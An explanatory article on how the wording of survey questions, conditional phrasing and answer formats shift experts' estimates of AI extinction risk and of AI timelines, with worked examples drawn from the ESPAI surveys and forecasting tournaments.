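# How question wording and answer formats change estimates of AI risk

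## How AI risk questions are asked and what the answers mean

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come mostly from asking people. Researchers call this elicitation, which means asking for someone's beliefs in a form that can be recorded and compared, usually a probability or a date. Some people volunteer a number. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals) at the AI company Anthropic, replied on the social network X to a colleague who had just resigned. He wrote, "[W]e really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the post in full.

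Hubinger's ">10%" is a minimum, so a person who believes 11% and a person who believes 60% could both write it. The outcome seems clear enough, because "all humans" leaves no survivors. The word "could" is ambiguous next to a probability, but Hubinger presumably meant the chance that AI does kill everyone, rather than the chance that it gains the ability. Other people in the same exchange had different outcomes and deadlines in mind. Jacob Coxon, the colleague who resigned, wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which was about four years off, and gave no probability. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in "the next few years", also without a number. Axios summed up all three as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline and not Hubinger's.

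A risk estimate of "10%" means little without a deadline. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to about 4% over four years and about 65% over a century. The constant rate is only for illustration, since probably nobody believes that AI poses the same risk every year.

Gaydio reported that Hubinger called the risk from present models low but worried about "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. The 10% estimate therefore presumably depends on assumptions about how likely such systems are by 2036 and what governments and companies will do about them, but the post states neither. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, supplied one of these assumptions by giving the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition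 that Hubinger had not attached.

Estimates of AI risk can be hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. People in the field often speak of p(doom), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization among the possible meanings of "doom". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about 1 in 10 over a hundred years, counting unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, listed five kinds of AI disaster and could not tell which of them Ord had counted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts that figure next to a 10–20% estimate of extinction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a reader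 could easily take the two for rival answers to the same question.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate is the probability of an outcome with nothing assumed about what happens first, while a conditional estimate assumes that some stated event or circumstance holds. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, explains the difference with a die. The chance of having rolled a two is 1/6, but it rises to 1/3 once you hear that the number is even. Two people can give these different answers without disagreeing about the die, because only one of them knows the number is even.

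The law of total probability ties the two kinds of estimate together. Let E be the outcome, say extinction within ten years, and C the condition, say that someone builds superintelligence in that time. P(E|C) is the probability of E given C. Then:

P(E) = P(E|C)P(C) + P(E|not C)P(not C)

The unconditional estimate is thus an average of two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. She puts the chance of extinction at 25% if it arrives and at 1% if it doesn't, so her unconditional estimate is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.106, or 10.6%. Two people who shared all her beliefs could appear to be far apart if one was asked for the chance of extinction and answered 10.6%, while the other was asked for the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives and answered 25%.

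Two people can also give the same unconditional estimate but disagree about the risk if superintelligence arrives. Ben thinks superintelligence is 90% likely. He puts extinction at 11.7% if it arrives and, like Anna, at 1% if it doesn't, so his unconditional estimate is also 10.6%. If a company announced superintelligence, Anna's estimate would more than double, while Ben's would barely change.

The conditional estimate, P(E|C), can be at most the unconditional estimate, P(E), divided by P(C), because no term in the formula is negative. It can therefore be up to 2.5 times the unconditional estimate if the condition has a 40% chance, and up to 100 times if the condition has a 1% chance.

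People freely mix conditional and unconditional statements when they talk about AI risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Hubinger's post, expected humans to lose control permanently "[i]f we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", Axios reported. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "I expect" suggests a probability above 50% and "meaningful risk" suggests a rather lower one, but the statements can be consistent because only the first is conditional on building superintelligence without more robust alignment.

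In a 2023 interview in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, Christiano gives something like a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, and also a 10–20% chance of AI takeover. Only the 50/50 figure is conditional on AI reaching human level, but "doom" may also cover more than takeover, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the condition.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord deliberately used a condition. He put the existential risk from all causes over the coming century at one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if great powers were certain not to go to war, which leaves 15%. Ord imagined pressing a button that rules out such a war, with more cooperation and less weapons-building as a result. The P(E|C) of the formula is instead the risk given that we learn in 2100 that no war broke out, and the great powers might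 still have spent the whole century arming against each other. A question that begins "if there is no war" can mean either thing, so respondents have to choose an interpretation.

### The answer formats and the people who answer

After settling the outcome, the deadline and any condition, the person asking must still choose the form of the answer. These sample questions show the common formats.

| Format | Sample question |
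|---|---|
| Free number | What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that AI causes human extinction by 2100? |
| Odds | Fill in the blank: the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 1 in ___. |
| Bins | Is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 under 1%, from 1% to under 10%, from 10% to under 50%, or 50% or more? |
| Likelihood words | Is human extinction from AI by 2100 very unlikely, unlikely, about as likely as not, likely or very likely? |
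| Fixed years | What is the probability that AI can do every human job by 2035? By 2050? |
| Fixed probabilities | By what year will there be a 10% chance that AI can do every human job? A 50% chance? |
| Open text | What effect, if any, do you expect AI to have on the survival of humanity, and why? |

The bins and the likelihood words are response categories, which are the answer options that a question offers. The formats overlap because a question with a fixed year can be answered with a free number, odds or a bin. A question that fixes a probability and asks for a year assumes that the probability will eventually reach that level. That is a strange assumption to make about extinction, so the sample questions for both date formats use a technological milestone.

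One real free-number question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints the 2023 wording. The question begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and then names the outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline, states no condition, and combines two quite different outcomes, extinction and disempowerment, in one probability.

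Three kinds of people answer most such questions. AI researchers know the technology firsthand, but most have no measured record as forecasters. Contest organizers selected superforecasters for their unusually accurate past forecasts, mostly on subjects other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) included both superforecasters and experts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Members of the public usually have neither technical knowledge nor a forecasting record, though they bear the risk too. Since 2025, FRI has surveyed them alongside experts and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

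### Medians, means and split ballots

The 1,321 researchers who answered the ESPAI question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer when all answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The two differ when answers are skewed, with many small ones and a few very large ones. Here, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. If everyone who answered 70% had answered 99%, the mean would have risen but the median would have stayed at 5%.

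Choosing between the median and the mean can reverse a comparison. Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their answers clustered tightly, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The models' median is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is well below the researchers' mean.

The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is closer to what a decision-maker needs if they cannot tell which respondents to trust and so give each equal weight. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks we probably live in a world where it is under 3%. That may be a fair account of where most of the probability lies, but the overall risk can be much higher. If someone is 90% sure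 that the risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 50%, they can correctly say it is "probably under 1%", yet by the law of total probability the chance of catastrophe is still about 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of an audience at Harvard University that used an adapted version of the ESPAI question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% among the AI researchers ESPAI surveyed. The poll added "unimpeded" in parentheses and had respondents choose a bin instead of giving a number. Its respondents also came from a different population, had chosen to attend the event, and answered more than two years later. There is no way to tell how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

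A split-ballot experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in the version they saw. It needs a fair number of respondents. Kauk calculated a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the researchers' answers. With that spread, the means of two groups of 660 people would typically differ by up to about 2.5 points through chance alone. For two groups of 100, that figure rises to more than 6 points. A small experiment could therefore easily miss a wording effect of five points, which is as large as the researchers' median. Even a large experiment can show only which wording produces higher answers, not which answers are closer to the truth.

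### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the rules of probability. Anna would be incoherent if she kept her 40% and her 25% but put the overall chance of extinction at 5%, because those two figures imply at least 10%. Anyone can check coherence without waiting for events. But coherent answers can still be wrong, as when someone is certain that AI will never hurt anybody, whatever happens.

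A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen, and likewise for other percentages. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry day is poorly calibrated, since it always rains after a 90% forecast, but is much more accurate, with an average score of 0.01.

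Neither test works directly for extinction, because it can happen at most once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival is only weak evidence. A 10% chance of extinction over the decade implies a 90% chance that humanity survives to 2036, and a 1% chance of extinction implies a 99% chance. Survival would therefore favor the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued roughly that no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction, yet people who hear Hubinger's "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Hinton, who has given figures of 10–20%, said much the same of anyone who offers such numbers, "They're just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Gold is right about the track record, but 10% still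 states a belief much more clearly than "meaningful risk" does. It means that the event seems to the speaker about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

One workaround is to test people's forecasts on other events and hope that the skill carries over, as a commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* proposed. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with the XPT. Of the tournament's 172 questions, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 whose answers became known. One question asked about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all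 close to zero.

That is a limited test, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. But for now, a good short-run record is little help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Until then, researchers can check whether a person's answers are coherent and whether a different wording would have changed them.

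## Four questions about extinction put to AI researchers

ESPAI allows both checks because AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the risk of extinction in four different wordings. The newest results are from October 2023. Another round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still lists the results as "coming soon".

In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. The means were further apart, from 9% to 19.4%.

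### Who took the survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to 20,066 researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. About 8% of the addresses failed. Of the people they could reach, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. For the 2022 round, they had written to a random half of the recent authors at two of the conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The 2016 round drew 352 responses from authors at the same two conferences.

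If 85% of people don't answer a survey, those who do may be unusually worried about AI. To guard against this, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer to the direct questions about extinction was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so respondents with a strong interest in the subject don't explain the median.

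That is weaker evidence about the mean. Suppose people who would answer 50% made up a tenth of the respondents but only a twentieth of the field. Their overrepresentation would raise the mean by about two points and could easily leave the median unchanged.

### The wordings and the results

One question, which went to every respondent, begins "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question then asks, "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be", meaning the impact "on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between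 them are "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad".

Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wordings. All three ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and only the cause and the deadline differ:

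- The AI-advances question is the one that Kauk reprinted, which gives the cause as "future AI advances" and sets no deadline.
- The loss-of-control question gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no deadline.
- The 100-year question repeats "future AI advances" and ends with "within the next 100 years".

About half of the respondents received the AI-advances question, and a quarter received each of the other two. No respondent answered more than one of the three. The 2022 survey did not include the 100-year question, and the 2016 survey included only the five-outcome question.

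| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
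| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(A dash marks a figure that Grace and colleagues don't print as a number.)

Grace and colleagues describe the last column inconsistently. In their abstract, between 38% and 51% of respondents give "at least" a 10% chance, but in their section on extinction, 41% to 51% give a "greater than" 10% chance. VentureBeat and IFLScience both repeated "greater than". The median for the loss-of-control question shows that "at least" is correct. If 51% of people had answered that question with more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. The 51% must therefore include people who answered 10%, a very common answer. IFLScience also called the 5% median a mean, when the mean was more than three times as high.

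*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Another general complaint about these questions is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. Either problem could distort every figure in the table, but neither obviously explains why one wording should draw higher answers than another.

### A narrower cause with a higher probability

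Extinction caused by humans failing to control advanced AI is presumably also extinction caused by AI advances. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for example by helping someone design a plague. So it would be inconsistent to give the loss-of-control question a higher probability than the AI-advances question. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the group that received the loss-of-control question should have given equal or lower answers. Instead, its median was twice that of the AI-advances group in both 2022 and 2023.

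Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was incoherent. Kauk's standard deviation for the AI-advances answers was 23 points. If the loss-of-control answers were about as spread out, the means of groups this size would typically differ by up to about 2.1 points through chance. They differed by 3.2 points, so it is unlikely that random assignment just happened to produce two groups with different views.

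The median doubled because of a small shift in the answers. On the AI-advances question, the median was 5%, but 47% of people answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% chose a number between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in that gap, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the group answers 10% or more. On the loss-of-control question, 51% did. That increase of about four percentage points could be due to chance, so the difference in means is better evidence that the wording mattered.

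"Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is a noun phrase, and it can sound as though the inability were already a fact. Some respondents may have assumed that humans can't control AI and estimated the chance of extinction in that case. This conditional estimate can be higher than their answer to the AI-advances question without contradicting it. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 40% chance of losing control and, if that happens, a 30% chance of extinction. She should answer 12%, but if she reads the question as conditional, she will answer 30%. If 18% of the group misread the question as Carla did, with the same estimates, that would account for the whole 3.2 points.

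Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some people how likely a flood in North America was to drown more than a thousand people, and others how likely an earthquake in California was to cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher probabilities, although every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Unlike "AI advances", the phrase "inability to control" at least suggests how everyone might die.

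A new split ballot could distinguish between these explanations. Half of the respondents would get the present wording, and half would get "What is the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI and that this causes human extinction?" The new wording should lower the answers if the conditional reading explains why they are high, but they should stay high if the story does.

The 100-year question passes the same kind of check, because extinction within 100 years is a special case of extinction at any time and its mean estimate was lower, at 14.4% against 16.2%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Taken literally, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next 100 years. Researchers might believe that, or they might not have paid much attention to the deadline.

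AI Impacts uses these relations to argue that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least 5%. It reasons that if half of one random group gives at least 5% for the next 100 years, then half of all researchers should give at least 5% for all time. That is sound if people's answers are coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control question implies that the median for AI advances should be at least 10%, and it was 5%. The logic alone therefore can't support the 5% floor, but the floor is probably still safe because all four medians reach it.

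### A lower mean when the question assumes HLMI

The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, and the AI-advances question doesn't. Most people who worry about extinction from AI worry about very capable AI, so assuming HLMI ought to raise the estimate or leave it about the same. But the mean estimate was lower with the assumption (9%) than without it (16.2%).

The two means are logically compatible, since AI might cause extinction without HLMI ever existing. Suppose one person's answers match both means and that person thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever existing. By the law of total probability, HLMI then contributes 0.09 × 0.9, or 8.1 points, to the overall risk. The other 8.1 points have to come from the 10% of cases without HLMI, so the chance of extinction in those cases would have to be 81%. If the person instead gives HLMI a 50% chance, the figure is still about 23%, more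 than twice the 9% risk with HLMI. The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance that it ever exists should be well above 50%. Hardly anyone can believe that AI is many times more dangerous if it stays below human level.

This gap can't be explained by differences in who responded, because nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. The three direct questions together had 2,637 answers, with a mean of about 16.6%. The five-outcome question had 2,704, with a mean of 9%. Even if all 67 extra people had answered 0%, leaving them out would raise that mean only to about 9.2%.

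Round numbers explain why the medians agree at 5% while the means are so far apart, but not why the answers differ. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, compared with 38% in 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues correctly note that the median has "remained constant at 5%" since 2016, but it would have doubled in 2022 if about another 2% of respondents had answered 10% or more.

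The outcomes are a better candidate because they differ between the questions. "Extremely bad" looks like the broader category, since it should cover extinction, severe disempowerment and other horrors, such as a permanent global dictatorship. That would make its lower mean even stranger. But a respondent might think that humanity could lose its power for good and still live fairly well. That respondent would count disempowerment in the direct question but put it under "on balance bad" in the five-outcome question. Respondents gave "on balance bad" 18% on average, which could include a substantial probability of disempowerment.

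AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in their written comments. Asking a random part of the sample about extinction alone would show how much disempowerment adds to the estimates.

Respondents saw the five-outcome question first and the direct question at the end, so anything in between that brought the dangers of AI to mind could also have raised the later answer. The published results can't separate this effect of question order from the effect of the change in wording.

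### Two possibilities or five

Partition dependence is the tendency of probability judgments to shift with how the possibilities are divided into categories. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked about the same event in two ways: how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Answers leaned toward 1/2 with the first wording and 1/7 with the second.

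In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by assigning equal probability to every category and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too. AI researchers know a lot about AI, but probably nobody knows much about how likely it is to cause extinction.

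A direct question about extinction suggests two possibilities, so it should pull answers toward 50%, while the five-outcome question should pull them toward 20%. Partition dependence therefore predicts a higher mean for the direct question, and the mean was indeed higher.

The size of the pull can be worked out under a simple model. Suppose that each answer is a weighted average of the equal share and the person's real belief, and that w is the weight on the equal share:

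answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

If w is the weight given to equal shares, then 16.2 = 50w + (1 − w) × belief for the AI-advances question, and 9 = 20w + (1 − w) × belief for the five-outcome question. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 7.2 = 30w, so w is 0.24 and the average belief is about 5.5%. A moderate pull toward equal shares could thus produce both means from a single belief lower than either.

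A model with two unknowns will fit most pairs of numbers, so the fit here is weak evidence for it. Also, if everyone gave 50% a weight of 0.24, nobody would answer the AI-advances question with less than 12%, but 53% of people answered with less than 10%.

It remains possible that about a quarter of the respondents gave equal shares, perhaps because they had no idea, and the rest reported what they believed. That would produce the same averages. If so, the data should contain a large cluster of people who answered 50% to the direct question and 20% to each of the five outcomes. AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, so anyone could check for this cluster.

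The mean answers for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. The first four are fairly close to 20%, which could reflect the pull toward an even split, but averaging people who disagree also flattens the numbers. If half of a group is sure of a good outcome and the other half is sure of a bad one, each outcome averages 50% even though nobody in the group answered 50%.

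A direct test of partition dependence would be to split a category. Half of the respondents would see the current line, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and half would see "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes" as separate lines. Respondents with coherent probabilities would give the two lines the same total as the single line. If partition dependence is strong, the total should rise noticeably, because an even split across all lines gives 33% to two lines out of six but 20% to one out of five.

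Partition dependence can't explain the loss-of-control result, because all three direct questions suggest the same two possibilities. It also can't explain why the five-outcome mean fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, when the five categories stayed the same. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey in 2023 and invited authors from more venues, although authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Since the mean fell that much without a change in categories, the number of categories may not explain the whole seven-point gap.

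### Earlier surveys with the same five outcomes

The five-outcome question is older than ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a version of it to 170 respondents from four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and they required HLMI only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey with the same five outcomes as ESPAI. That survey received 373 answers to this question, mostly from authors at the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2016.

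| Outcome | Mean, Müller and Bostrom 2012–13 | Mean, ESPAI 2023 | Median, ESPAI 2016 | Median, Zhang and colleagues 2019 | Median, ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 28% | 29% | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 9% | 5% | 2% | 5% |

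Müller and Bostrom's mean for the worst outcome is twice the 2023 figure. The label "existential catastrophe" may be part of the reason, since it includes any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But the answers also depended heavily on who was asked. When two groups answered the same question at about the same time, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome a 24% chance on average, while researchers on a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI gave it 8%. The most-cited group, which most resembles ESPAI's respondents, came within a percentage point of the 2023 mean, though only 29 of them replied.

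The 2% median in 2019 is harder to interpret. Most of Zhang's respondents saw a weaker definition, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. These respondents and the minority who saw the ESPAI definition did not differ significantly in how good they expected the overall impact to be, though one could argue that weaker machines are less dangerous. Expectations on that measure did not differ significantly from 2016 either. So the drop from 5% to 2% may not reflect any real change in opinion, since small differences in the answers can move a median when many of them are close to zero.

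### Who answers and what they are asked

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the AI researchers.

ESPAI's 100-year question is the closest match, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The leaders' median is five times as high, and their mean is more than twice as high. Differences in wording could explain some of the gap. The summit question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It also left out the word "severe". But its period was 74 years instead of 100, which should lower the answers.

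Ord's estimates, in which AI made up about 60% of total existential risk, allow a rough correction for the other causes. If the same proportion held for the leaders, their median for AI alone would be about 15%, still three times the researchers' 5%. AI safety leaders may well attribute an even larger share to AI, which would widen the gap.

Unsurprisingly, people who work on preventing extinction think it is fairly likely. Many of them chose the work for that reason, and the organizers invited them because of the work. They may also know the arguments better. The survey can't show which of these matters more, and it covers only attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly.

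ESPAI contains a smaller version of the same comparison, with the wording and the date held constant. On the direct questions, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues also report a much bigger difference on the five-outcome question, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who hadn't. The 71% is hard to believe, because elsewhere they give a median of 5% for people who had "thought more", and a group in which 71% answer above 10% can't have a median of 5%. Unless the two groups were defined differently, one of the figures is wrong.

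Seniority made little difference. Of all respondents, 58% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and among those with more than 10,000 citations 56% did.

The mean varied by at most five points across ESPAI's direct wordings, from 14.4% to 19.4%. The five-outcome format changed it by up to ten points. The means for AI researchers and AI safety leaders differed by about twenty points, but AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between those two surveys, and the researchers might give higher answers today. The summit's organizers could have removed most of the doubt by giving a random half of their attendees ESPAI's exact wording.

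## Asking for a year versus asking for a probability

A risk estimate with a deadline depends partly on how soon very capable AI will exist. ESPAI also asks how soon that will be, and changing the answer format can shift the answers by decades.

AI Impacts gives a random half of the respondents the fixed-years format. They state the probability that AI will have reached some milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half get the fixed-probabilities format and state how many years it will take until the probability is 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent keeps the same format for the whole survey, so they don't notice that the two formats lead them to different answers.

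In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI. The fixed-years group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's after 17 years. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. That shift probably reflects a change of opinion, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way and the dates also moved significantly within the fixed-probabilities group.

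The gap already appears in the raw answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the medians for the first survey, and Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) gives them for 2023. In some cases the median year in one format is also a year that the other format asked about, so the two can be compared directly.

| Milestone | Survey | Years ahead | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
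|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 2016 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 2016 | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 2016 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 2016 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 2016 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 2016 | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| HLMI | 2023 | 20 | 50% | 30% |
| FAOL | 2016 | 50 | 10% | 3% |

(The HLMI question asks about 40 years instead of 50 because of a typo in 2016, which AI Impacts kept so that later surveys would be comparable.)

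The effect is common but has exceptions, although AI Impacts calls it universal. The two formats agree exactly on truck drivers at ten years. Levermore (2023) compared the formats on ten narrower tasks, also at ten years, and found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two. The effect seems to be weaker for milestones that people expect soon.

### How three answers become a curve

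To combine the two formats, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. Suppose Dana, in the fixed-probabilities group, and Erik, in the fixed-years group, each give their group's 2023 median answers for HLMI. Dana gives 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Erik gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

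The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a standard model of waiting times. It starts at zero today and rises toward 100%, and two numbers (its shape and its scale) determine how. If F(t) is the curve's probability after t years, the computer looks for the shape and scale that make the squared errors as small as possible. For Dana, it minimizes:

(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

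The curve that best fits Dana's answers has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years, and it comes within one percentage point of all three. Erik's best curve, with a shape of about 1.3 and a scale of about 40 years, fits less closely, giving 13%, 27% and 51% where he said 10%, 30% and 50%. Dana's curve reaches 50% after 20 years and Erik's after 39.

The last step is to average the curves, one year at a time. After 25 years Dana's curve is at 61% and Erik's is at 34%, so the average is about 47%. The average reaches 50% after about 27 years, a date neither of them gave. The 2023 survey's headline date of 2047, 24 years ahead, comes from the same method and lies between one group's 17 years and the other's 34.

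Averaging the years directly would not work, because some people write "never". Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years. With a few of them in the data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. If we average the curves instead, a person who says "never" contributes a curve that stays near zero, and one such person in a hundred lowers the average probability by at most one percentage point.

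Before fitting any curves, Grace and colleagues removed answers in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible for a milestone that stays reached. About 200 participants had given at least one such answer. Some people gave three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, perhaps because they thought they had to divide 100% among the three dates. Someone who believes 20%, 50% and 100% would then write 20%, 30% and 50%, and the fitted curve would put the milestone much too late. Grace and colleagues removed these answers only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Any that remain can only make the fixed-years forecasts later, and they could be counted in the published responses.

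### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reviewed these steps for the 2023 data and replaced several. The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each person gives three answers, so the curve often can't match all three. One respondent gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and also tried a different measure of error. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, presumably because most of the gamma curves were close enough.

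Adamczewski's result also depended heavily on taking the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean, and on merging the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, with equal weight for each.

| Forecast | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

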